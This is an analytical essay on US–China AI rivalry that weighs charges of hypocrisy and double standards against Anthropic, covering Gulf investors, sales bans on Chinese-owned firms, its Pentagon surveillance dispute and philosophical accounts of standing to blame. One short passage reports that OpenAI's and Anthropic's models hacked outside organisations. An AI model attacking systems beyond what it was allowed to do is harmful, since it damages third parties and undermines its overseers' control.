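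A pause would work as a signal because it would require a large sacrifice. A government that only wanted to hold China back would be unlikely to stop its own companies first, so a pause would give Beijing evidence that Washington had other aims. It would also partly meet CCTV's demand that Washington show that its rules bind American companies. Anthropic's steps involve too little sacrifice to send this signal. In November it put off training its next model by six weeks, which Lifland's group estimates delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

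The obvious objection to a pause is that Chinese developers could close a gap of several months while the Americans paused. If the talks then failed, the two sides would be in the close race that Anthropic fears. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A short pause with a fixed end date might limit how far Chinese developers caught up and still send much of the signal. But only Washington could impose one on every American developer, and Bessent has ruled it out.

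### Faulting China's safety work while shutting it out

Another way to press the charge starts from Anthropic's criticism of Chinese developers:

1. Anthropic faults Chinese developers for poor safety practice.
2. Exchanges with American developers would improve that practice.
3. Anthropic wants to shut Chinese developers out of those exchanges.
4. Anthropic therefore helps to cause the failing it complains about.

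Premise 3 lumps together very different exchanges. Anthropic wants to cut off chips, remote computing and distillation, none of which is mainly a way to learn about safety. It supports dialogue with Chinese safety experts, and Chinese engineers can read the research that American developers publish. The Cairo Review's essay claims that American policy has blocked an international safety regime. Yet its author recalls a closed-door meeting at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 where China presented its own network of safety organisations, so experts could evidently still meet more than two years after the sweeping chip controls began.

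Premise 2 is also doubtful. A developer doesn't need foreign help to publish its test results, and according to Anthropic's figures, most leading Chinese developers had published none.

The argument is stronger for joint testing and for safety methods that American developers haven't published. Tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon are hard to learn from papers, because the questions and correct answers could help an attacker. A Chinese developer may be unable to get good tests without a partner. An American developer that refused to share its tests would be withholding a remedy, though for a good reason.

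A rogue Chinese system could do damage in America, so Amodei's own view gives him a selfish reason to share with Chinese developers any method for keeping AI under control that adds little to a model's power. Withholding such a method would be a practical inconsistency. The chip controls may also reduce safety testing in China, since tests use computing power too, and a developer that runs short might cut its tests before its training.

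### Hostile language

The remaining version concerns what Amodei says about China, whatever policy he favours:

1. Amodei says that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation.
2. He calls its government authoritarian and a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger.
3. Language like this makes cooperation less likely.
4. He therefore damages what he says the world needs.

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, made this case in the letter The Straits Times printed on 24 September. He grants that Amodei's assessment of China and his arguments for export controls may be sound, but he questions "how much emphasis on that threat is useful". He doubts that Beijing will negotiate after being described this way, and he expects the language to put extra pressure on Western democracies that already worry about falling behind.

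Events so far have not supported his doubt about Beijing. The White House announced the incident channel the day after his letter appeared. But Beijing was dealing with Trump and could ignore Anthropic. The essay may still have helped Chinese officials who oppose a slowdown, since the commerce ministry cited it as proof of American intentions.

Falcucci mentions a study of Western opinion without naming it. His description fits an experiment in Ghosn and Bayram's *The Cost of Dehumanization* (2025). In a nationally representative sample of Americans, people became more likely to oppose cooperating with an adversary country when politicians used dehumanising images of it. The images were harder to dispel when they came from Republicans.

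Amodei's words are milder than that. "Authoritarian" describes how a government rules, and "grave danger" is a prediction about what a Chinese lead would bring. Neither treats Chinese people as less than human. He is also a businessman, while the experiment was about politicians. Falcucci acknowledges that it measured the public's reactions, while leaders make the decisions. Ghosn and Bayram note that politicians who talk tough still cooperate with adversaries when national security requires it.

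Other experiments used messages closer to Amodei's. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu showed Americans real statements about security threats from China. Support for an assertive foreign policy rose among both Democrats and Republicans, whichever party the messenger belonged to. But a voter can want both an assertive policy and a safety agreement, as Amodei does, so this result supports premise 3 only indirectly.

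Tone may do harm of its own. *Angry Rhetoric*, by Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo, studied belligerent language about leaving international organisations, using the World Trade Organization as its case, and found that tone affected people's support for cooperation independently of substance. Amodei's remark to CBS about biological weapons, which Shultz quotes, shows tone working against substance. He was describing a treaty that the two countries could probably sign, but he said, "Even the Chinese don't want that," which would have been friendly without the word "even".

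But friendly statements may not make up for hostile ones. *How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US–China trade cooperation* reports survey experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China. In both countries, people reacted more strongly to rhetoric about a trading partner's past bad behaviour than about its past good behaviour. If AI is like trade, Amodei's warnings will influence the public more than his offers to coordinate, and Chinese accounts of American bad faith will do the same damage in China.

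Falcucci would rather stress what both countries stand to lose, as negotiators could in the Cold War arms talks that Amodei mentions. That emphasis seems better suited to Beijing than to Washington, where Amodei also has to win support. The Trump administration has shown little interest in slowing down, and a writer who seemed soft on China would probably persuade few people there. A known hawk may also find it easier to defend an agreement at home. If the warnings are accurate, the officials who decide on chip sales also need to hear them.

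### Why a DeepSeek researcher distrusts Anthropic

A slowdown would also need the cooperation of the people who build Chinese models. Zhang describes one of them in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a personal blog post about the future of AI, which went viral. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips calculate quickly. He expects AI to match him at this within six months to a year, and he mourns the loss. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," because other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway.

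Thompson's acquaintances reason about China in much the same way. Someone who races only because others do might stop if the others stopped, so Liu's post is a small piece of evidence against the claim that China won't slow down.

Liu distrusts American developers because he doubts they will make AI widely available. He imagines one future in which living standards rise for everybody and another in which a few companies keep the best systems for a tiny minority. He asks readers to guess which they would get if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, and writes, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." He doesn't speak for Beijing either. He breaks off a remark about communism because he worries that it won't get past the censors.

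One post doesn't show what a whole profession thinks, though its popularity suggests that it resonated with many readers. Politer language from Amodei would do little to reassure Liu, because Anthropic keeps its models closed and wants American companies to stay one to two years ahead, which is close to the future Liu fears. He might be more receptive to an agreement that guaranteed Chinese users a share of the best AI, as Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would.

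## Double standards between states

Anthropic won't sell to Chinese-owned companies, partly because they answer to an authoritarian government. Yet its shareholders include MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, an absolute monarchy in the United Arab Emirates. The Intercept article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a double standard.

A double standard means treating two cases differently when no difference between them justifies it. The charge rests on an old principle, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in *The Concept of Law* (1961) as treating like cases alike and different cases differently. Hart pointed out that this gives no guidance until someone decides which differences matter. A landlord who evicts one tenant for keeping a dog but lets another keep one can't justify this by saying that the second tenant is taller, but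 he might if she is blind and has a guide dog. China and Abu Dhabi differ in many ways, so the charge depends on whether any of those differences bears on a developer's stated reason for refusing China.

### Gulf money and Gulf data centres

The Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 launched MGX in 2024. MGX, which owns a stake in Anthropic, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes. Biddle complains that Anthropic warned against authoritarian AI in *2028* without mentioning MGX, and that it seldom acknowledges the stake in public. Anthropic hasn't hidden the stake, though. The announcement of its May 2026 funding round names MGX among the significant investors, and GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that also invested, posted the announcement on its website.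 Qatar's sovereign fund also increased its investment, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

Amodei had defended taking Gulf money almost a year before Biddle wrote. In a staff message of July 2025, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he said that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though it would "enrich dictators". He wasn't happy about this, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* reports that he said the investments would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", to keep the investors from gaining leverage over the company. He admitted that the hope of more money in later rounds could still give them some leverage.

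Amodei was right about the enrichment. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the close on 19 November 2026, and that it had bought more when the company went public. The limits on influence are harder to check. According to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, it was unclear whether MGX's backing of AI companies came with board seats, which would let MGX see far more than an ordinary shareholder does.

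OpenAI has closer ties to Abu Dhabi. MGX co-led its $122 billion funding round, and OpenAI is also behind Stargate UAE, a huge data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, with Oracle, Nvidia and G42. The project is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI presented in 2025 as a way for countries to build on democratic rather than authoritarian AI. This is a weak answer to the charge of a double standard, because hosting American models doesn't make the Emirati government answerable to voters. A better answer would be that Abu Dhabi would buy from China if American companies stayed away, but that is a reason to compete with China in any country, whatever its political system.

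Biddle's comparison is slightly inexact, because taking money from one country and refusing to sell to another are different kinds of deal. It is more exact to compare how companies treat investors from different countries, or customers from different countries. Some American AI companies, including SpaceX, were shutting Chinese investors out of their share offerings in June, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. SpaceX has MGX as an investor. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Turkmenistan, as well as Vietnam and Laos, both one-party communist states, but not China or Russia. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* also includes Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Vietnam and Turkmenistan.

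If authoritarian rule were enough to disqualify a country, both lists would be much shorter.

### Chinese companies outside China

Developers also disagree about whether to treat a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but the sales are legal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*).

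In Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, OpenAI replied that it doesn't allow access from inside China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its tools in places where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. In June it cut off users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and told the US government. Google replied that its terms forbid distillation and that geographical limits can't stop a sophisticated customer.

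Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Anthropic's models if companies based in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell own more than 50% of it, directly or through other firms. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. The Decoder reported that it also covers companies that Russian, Iranian or North Korean owners control. Chhabra told the Senate that no other leading developer had gone this far.

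Anthropic's main reason is that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and can press them to do so wherever they operate. If so, an address in Singapore does little to reduce the danger, and OpenAI's policy has a gap. The address may still help with enforcement, because a seller can more easily investigate or sue a customer there. OpenAI did catch the suspected distillation, though perhaps only after Alibaba had learned something useful. A merit of OpenAI's approach is that it judges customers partly by what they do, so a Chinese-owned logistics firm in Singapore with no link to the army could buy from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

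Anthropic's stricter rule has been hard to enforce. In June it told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba didn't comment. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favors denying Chinese companies the most advanced models wherever those companies operate, which would add a legal penalty to a rule like Anthropic's.

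Beijing also appears to apply a double standard. It condemns American technological hegemony but blocks ChatGPT at home. Its reason is that a foreign company's chatbot could undermine the political order, a concern that resembles Anthropic's worry about Chinese AI spreading abroad.

### What sets China apart

Of the differences between China and these other states, the severity of Chinese repression is the closest to what Anthropic usually says. The repression in Xinjiang is extreme, and China rules far more people than any Gulf monarchy. But Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, gave China 9 points out of 100 in its 2024 edition, compared with 18 for the UAE, 8 for Saudi Arabia and 2 for Turkmenistan. Severity might justify treating China worse than the UAE, but it can't explain why Saudi and Turkmen customers are welcome.

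Refusing to sell also protects people most where the government couldn't otherwise get the technology. A developer worried mainly about repression would have a stronger case for leaving Turkmenistan than for leaving China, because Turkmenistan has to import surveillance systems that China can build itself. The developer could defend staying in Turkmenistan on the grounds that ordinary people there benefit from a chatbot, but ordinary Chinese people would benefit too.

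Biddle takes the comparison further, pointing out that American agencies use AI for intelligence, war and the repression of ethnic minorities. The relevant difference is that American courts, voters and newspapers can restrain those agencies, but this matters only to the extent that they actually do so.

Military power and hostility fit the developers' choices much better. Chhabra's testimony is mostly about these two things. He said the Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, that it channels commercial AI into the army, and that China has more than 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity. The UAE poses no comparable threat to America. Hostility also explains why Anthropic's ownership rule covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, which Washington classes as adversaries, but not Vietnam or Laos.

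The word "adversary" predicts the developers' behaviour better than the word "authoritarian". If China held free elections next year but kept its shipyards, its claim to Taiwan and its ambition to lead in AI, most of what Chhabra said would still apply. If Vietnam's Communist Party became harsher but stayed on good terms with Washington, Anthropic would probably go on selling there. Anthropic's announcement of the ownership rule uses "authoritarian" and "adversary" for China as if they meant the same thing.

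China can also build frontier AI, while no Gulf state has yet done so. A Chinese customer might use distillation to build a competing model, and Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for not selling to Chinese companies. But Anthropic still sells in France, where companies also build advanced models, so its concern must be capable developers in hostile countries.

The UAE's partnership with the United States is also a real difference. In 2024, President Biden named the UAE a major defence partner, a status that only India had held before. A partner is less likely to use the technology against America, but partnerships can change. EnterpriseAM describes both the UAE and its investment firm as neutral and "partner to all", which presumably includes Beijing. The partnership also doesn't make the UAE any less of a dictatorship.

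The last possible justification for treating states differently is how much control the other side gains over the technology. Amodei's memo makes this argument, and it is a good one. A minority shareholder can't read a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and the company can refuse the shareholder's requests. But the same argument would permit a small, passive Chinese shareholding. It also helps OpenAI less, because a government can send police or soldiers into any data centre on its soil and may control the electricity supply. OpenAI can encrypt its models and guard the building, but it has still given Abu Dhabi more control over its technology than a shareholder would have.

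Anthropic's best defence combines these points. It could say that it fears an authoritarian great power, because only a country that is both authoritarian and powerful could use a lead in AI to spread repression around the world. The Gulf monarchies are authoritarian but too small to dominate anyone else, so their case is different. This defence answers Biddle on the central claim of *2028*, which is about who leads. It also explains why authoritarianism matters, since a powerful democracy might do less harm with the same lead. But it doesn't account for the rule against North Korean owners, who are in no position to lead in AI, and it can't support a general objection to doing business with dictators.

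Most of these differences therefore support the claim that China is a dangerous rival. A developer that relies on them should say that it objects to China as a rival, and stop implying that authoritarian rule disqualifies a customer or an investor. It would lose some moral authority, because a democratic country could also become a rival. But cooperation would be easier to discuss, because Beijing could accept limits on its AI without changing how it governs. Authoritarian rule might still matter if it made Chinese promises less reliable.

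### Who belongs in a coalition of democracies

The same ambiguity affects plans for an international alliance on AI. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies. According to Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), members would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and chipmaking technology among "trusted partners", and restrict access for adversaries. But the democracies and the trusted partners needn't be the same countries.

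Requiring members to have free elections and independent courts would exclude the UAE and Qatar. The coalition would also need a rule for members that become less democratic, and someone to apply it. The Gulf monarchies could join if membership depended on friendship with Washington, but the coalition would then be an ordinary alliance and shouldn't be called a coalition of democracies. It could instead admit any state that meets standards of conduct, such as accepting outside tests of its models, reporting incidents and preventing the resale of chips. China could meet those standards, which is probably why Amodei wouldn't choose them.

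Washington already departs from the first two tests when it suspects that chips will be diverted. In November it began requiring companies in Singapore and four other countries to apply for export licences for advanced chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). Singapore is a close American partner, and Washington's most likely worry is that the chips would end up serving Chinese companies.

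The test matters because the UAE has so much to offer. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated in *The Compute Coalition* what the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth over its life in ten countries. The UAE came first and the United States second, largely because projects there start running soonest, after about 22 and 24 months respectively. The same researchers want democracies to build AI infrastructure together. They argue that the countries hosting it will shape how people use AI, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and so cause accidents. Both arguments count against putting a large share of the world's AI chips in Abu Dhabi.

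Ryan thinks the whole design is too narrow, because inspectors need access to the countries where the danger is. He notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system covered rivals as well as friends. He also warns that a coalition claiming democratic authority weakens that claim by excluding most of the countries that must live with its rules. Admitting an absolute monarchy while excluding poorer democracies that have no chips or capital to offer would weaken the claim further.

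### Chris Brown's defence of selective treatment

Consistency may matter less than critics think, as Chris Brown, a British theorist of international relations, argues in "Selective Humanitarianism: In Defence of Inconsistency" (2003), an essay about military intervention to stop atrocities. Critics of such wars ask why a government that intervenes in one country ignores similar suffering in another, and conclude that its humanitarian reasons are a pretence. Brown answers that states nearly always act from mixed motives. He also doubts that any rule could settle in advance where to intervene, because cases differ in what force could achieve and what losses it would bring, so leaders have to judge each one. If they had to help everyone or no one, they would usually help no one, which would not benefit the people they might have saved.

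A developer could borrow this argument to say that it can't avoid every bad government but may still be right to refuse the one that could do the most damage. Amodei's remark about bad people benefiting is close to this view. He might add that Anthropic needs enormous sums to compete, and that the world would be less safe if a more careless company took its place.

The analogy is imperfect because a government that intervenes selectively may be short of soldiers, while a company that turns down an investor gives up only money. The company could reply that it needs the money for a good cause, but so could OpenAI and xAI, both of which MGX has funded.

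Choosing cases by self-interest is also different from choosing them by judgment. In *The New Military Humanism* (1999), the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky objected that NATO bombed Serbia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians while Turkey, a NATO member, was attacking its own Kurds with American weapons. If the choice of cases depends on alliances rather than suffering, people stop believing that "humanitarian" describes anyone's reasons. The word "authoritarian" could lose credibility in the same way. Chinese officials would learn that it means "rival", and Gulf rulers would learn that a large enough investment buys an exemption, so the label would give neither any reason to reform.

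One way to tell judgment from self-interest is to see whether a company follows its principle when doing so would lose it money. Anthropic gave up Chinese-owned customers, which counts in its favour. But some of them were copying its models to compete with it, so the ban also served its business. In the Gulf, Amodei decided not to follow the principle when doing so would have brought only a loss. Brown would rightly say that this doesn't make the ban on Chinese-owned companies a mistake, since a company with mixed motives can still have a good policy. But it does make the stated principle a poor guide to whether Anthropic will take money from friendly dictatorships in future.

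### Removing the double standard

American developers could remove the double standard by treating the Gulf states as they treat China, or by treating China more as they treat the Gulf states. Consistency alone doesn't favour either option, since a company that armed every dictator equally would also be consistent.

Refusing to work with Gulf states might cost developers less than they suggest. In the estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, even a short war with Iran would leave an Emirati data centre worth about 1.7% less than an American one. A long war would widen the gap to 7.8% and put the UAE in sixth place. Iran's military has threatened Stargate UAE by name. India, a democracy, would rise to second place if it could finish its projects a year sooner. These figures come from an illustrative model. American sites are also running short of power, so companies couldn't simply move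 everything home. Gulf money would be harder to replace, though Anthropic can now raise funds on the stock market. Anthropic could also stop selling in Turkmenistan at little cost.

Cooperating with China doesn't require selling it chips or models. Amodei accepts dealings with dictators when they are narrow and give the dictators no leverage. An incident hotline or shared safety protocols would meet both conditions at least as well as MGX's shares do, and would do much less to enrich anyone. If those conditions justify dealing with Abu Dhabi, Anthropic can't reject such projects with Beijing merely because China is authoritarian.

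## Hypocrisy, motive and the standing to criticise

For more than twenty years, China's State Council Information Office has answered the US State Department's annual survey of human rights abroad with a report on human rights in the United States. China uses the report to argue that the United States' own record disqualifies it from criticising other countries.

Hypocrisy is a fault in the speaker, whereas a double standard is a fault in the judgement, however well the speaker behaves. A father who smokes can be hypocritical in scolding his daughter for smoking and still be right that it will damage her lungs. Anthropic applies a double standard if it treats China and Abu Dhabi differently for no good reason. If it does what it condemns in Beijing, its reasoning may be sound, but it is poorly placed to criticise.

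### Why hypocrites lose standing

Standing to criticise is a speaker's entitlement to blame someone else. Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, imagine that Jeff and Kate both cheat in a law school admissions test. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks, "Who are you to blame me?" She is denying that Jeff is entitled to scold her, not that she cheated or that cheating is wrong.

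The philosopher R. Jay Wallace explained in 2010 why a reply like Kate's has force. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism. A hypocrite protects his own interest but ignores other people's, so he treats them as if they mattered less, although people are morally equal. Fritz and Miller agree about equality but think Wallace's explanation covers too little, because people can also blame hypocritically in private, where the criticism reaches nobody. This gap hardly matters between governments, which mostly blame each other in public.

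G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) begins with an Israeli ambassador who condemned Palestinian attacks on civilians and added that attacks on soldiers would be a different matter. Cohen describes two ways to discredit such a critic without defending the attacks. One can reply that the critic's side does similar things, or that it helped to cause the attacks, for example by leaving its opponents no better way to fight.

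Cohen's point about causes is awkward for American AI developers. Anthropic faults Chinese developers for neglecting safety tests, but the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu says he joined the race because other companies would build the same systems anyway. If Chinese companies can match the pace American companies set only by neglecting safety tests, the American companies share some responsibility for that neglect, however careful their own testing is.

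Fritz and Miller don't think that breaking a rule is enough to make someone a hypocrite. If Jeff blames himself for cheating, he can still blame Kate. A hypocrite has broken a rule and is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not himself, with no good reason for the difference. Their argument that he loses his standing has five steps:

1. A hypocrite has this unequal disposition to blame.
2. Anyone who has it rejects the impartiality of morality, at least as regards that rule.
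3. To reject impartiality is to reject the equality of persons.
4. That equality is what gives each of us the right to blame others for breaking the rule.
5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right.

Step 5 is doubtful. A man who thinks ordinary people shouldn't be allowed to vote rejects the basis of his own right to vote, but he still has that right. Fritz and Miller need to explain why the right to blame is easier to lose.

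Macalester Bell objected in 2013 to the idea that hypocrites lose their standing to blame. She pointed out that people also blame others in mean, petty or arrogant ways, and nobody concludes that an arrogant critic has lost the right to criticise. If hypocrisy is just another fault of this kind, hypocrites may still criticise too. Fritz and Miller reply that hypocrisy is special because a hypocrite rejects the equality that gives people the right to blame one another. But an arrogant person also thinks himself above other people, so it isn't clear that this sets hypocrisy apart. All three can agree, though, that a hypocrite's accusation may be true.

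### What Beijing can point to

These theories are about individuals, and a government consists of many people who disagree and are replaced over time. Still, governments can condemn their own past conduct and change it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the programme two years later. By Fritz and Miller's test, this restored some of the US government's standing to criticise, because it had stopped making an exception of itself.

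Beijing can cite newer examples of US surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, described to a federal appeals court how much data the defence department and other agencies collect.

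Beijing can also point to American safety failures. American companies criticise Chinese testing, yet in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their own models had hacked outside organisations. They at least disclosed this themselves, as critics must do to keep their standing when they share the fault they criticise. Anthropic's Dario Amodei even gave one such attack as a reason to slow down, though he chose one by a competitor's model rather than Anthropic's own.

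Beijing does badly on the same test. It tracks the Uyghurs with facial recognition and blames Washington for surveillance but never blames itself, which is the disposition Fritz and Miller describe. *Let's See You Do Better* (2023) defends a different rule, under which people may criticise others by a standard only if they do better by it themselves. If Washington spied on its own people less than Beijing does but admitted no fault, it could criticise Beijing under this rule but not under Fritz and Miller's. If it spied just as much but was repentant, it could criticise Beijing only under Fritz and Miller's rule. Both rules probably bar Beijing from blaming Washington for domestic surveillance.

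Standing also depends on who is speaking. Amodei doesn't run the National Security Agency, so its record can't by itself make him a hypocrite. Helping the government spy on Americans would count against him, and perhaps keeping quiet about it would too. *A Duty Not to Remain Silent* argues that people who are involved in a matter can be hypocrites by failing to blame as well as by blaming. Anthropic is involved, because it has supplied AI to American intelligence agencies.

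### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether Anthropic applies its standard at home. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

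On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. He argued that AI can combine scattered, individually innocuous data into a picture of any person's whole life, automatically and on a massive scale. Anthropic's *2028* makes a similar argument about repression in China. Amodei added that such surveillance, if legal, was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, so he was holding his own government to a higher standard than the law required.

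His refusal on weapons is a weaker test, because he objected mainly that today's AI is too unreliable for them, and said fully autonomous weapons might later prove critical to national defence.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In October Anthropic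 asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that is true, keeping the ban would barely have restricted the Pentagon, and the dispute was mostly about whether a supplier may set such limits. But Parnell's assurance may not cover buying personal data, which Amodei says is legal.

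Anthropic kept to its standard at some cost. It had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and it gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If these included OpenAI and Google, the two companies have less standing than Anthropic to criticise Chinese surveillance. Some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

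However, Anthropic's ban protects only Americans, not Chinese citizens whose messages an American agency reads. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and told CBS that America must defend itself against "autocratic adversaries". Domestic surveillance is arguably worse than foreign surveillance, because a government can use it to jail its own critics and stay in power but has less power over people abroad. If Anthropic's principle is that governments shouldn't conduct mass surveillance of their own people, it has applied that principle to both countries. But it can't claim to be defending everyone's privacy.

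The ban was also only a contract term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The company was therefore relying on a government promise it could hardly check, which is what it worries about in dealing with Beijing. It could have sued in an American court over a breach, but only if it had found out about it.

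### When "you too" is a fair answer

Suppose an American official says that China uses AI to repress the Uyghurs, and a Chinese official answers that America spies on its own citizens. Logicians call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It is a fallacy if the Chinese official means that the accusation is false or that the repression is acceptable, because both governments may be doing wrong.

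The same words can be a fair answer if the American is claiming the moral authority to rebuke China, because his own government's conduct is relevant to that claim. In *Who are the global terrorists?*, Chomsky calls it a moral truism that people must apply to themselves any principle they apply to their antagonists. A Chinese official who asks whether Washington accepts this is asking which principle the American is applying. He might learn that the American objects only to surveillance that a court can't review, which would be a more precise complaint and perhaps a better one. In *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, Yaure similarly defends challenges to a critic's standing because they can start a conversation that brings the two sides' moral understanding closer.

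The reply "you too" is also fair when the original claim was a comparison. The argument in *2028* for a democratic lead in AI depends on America behaving better with that lead than China would, so American surveillance is direct evidence about it. Some American surveillance doesn't refute the argument, because America could still behave much better than China, but Anthropic can't dismiss it as a change of subject.

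Negotiators can also use the reply to ask that a rule bind both sides, as the broadcaster CCTV did with American AI rules. The US government could meet that demand without conceding anything about Xinjiang.

### Blame and prediction

A person can think that someone deserves blame without blaming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on blame discusses the risk of confusing the two. Predicting what someone will do is different from both because it needn't involve moral judgement. A burglar, for example, has little standing to blame other burglars but may be very good at predicting which houses they will try next.

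The difference matters in a negotiation. Imagine an American and a Chinese official discussing an agreement on AI.

"You hid an accident from us for six weeks," the American says. "That was irresponsible, and I don't believe you will report the next one."

"I suspect your companies hid one for two months," says her Chinese counterpart. "You have no right to lecture me."

She asks her delegation, which confirms it. "Then I withdraw the lecture," she says. "Will you report the next one?"

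She was right to withdraw the lecture, because his objection to it was sound. But her prediction still stands, because American secrecy doesn't make China more likely to report an accident. To change her mind, he would have to point to something about China, such as a new reporting law or access for inspectors.

His reply may even have made an agreement less likely. Suppose they are discussing a pacing agreement that is worthwhile for each side only if the other is more than 50% likely to keep it. She thinks Beijing is 40% likely to keep it and he thinks Washington is 60% likely, so only he would sign. Once she confirms what he had only suspected, he might lower his estimate of Washington to 45%, while she still puts Beijing at 40%. Now neither should sign. Diplomats who bring up broken agreements on both sides likewise give each government a reason to trust the other less.

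A charge of hypocrisy can still weaken a prediction if it exposes a double standard in how the speaker reads the evidence. Suppose the American believes that her own companies will report their next accident, despite those two months of silence. She then can't treat six weeks of silence as proof that China won't report its own, unless she knows of some other difference, such as that an American newspaper would probably uncover an accident anyway. Otherwise, she should trust Beijing more or her own side less.

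Much of what Amodei says about China is prediction. His claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger depends on what the Communist Party would do, and Anthropic's own conduct is mostly irrelevant to it. His standing to criticise does matter when he condemns the party for repression, but an American negotiator doesn't need that condemnation to judge whether to sign an agreement.

### Anthropic's commercial motive

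Two of the researchers whom the Global Times interviewed about Amodei's September essay questioned his motives. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, said that cheap and rapidly improving Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's closed ones. She thinks Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics and AI group in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe that AI will decide national security. This, he said, gives the company more political influence, keeps out competitors and raises its valuation. Liu also said that the long-term risks deserve serious attention, People's Daily Online reported.

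Americans say similar things. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but observes that all his proposals would benefit his company. For example, Amodei wants the government to require every developer to do the testing that Anthropic already does. In September, he was not worried enough about AI to delay selling shares to the public.

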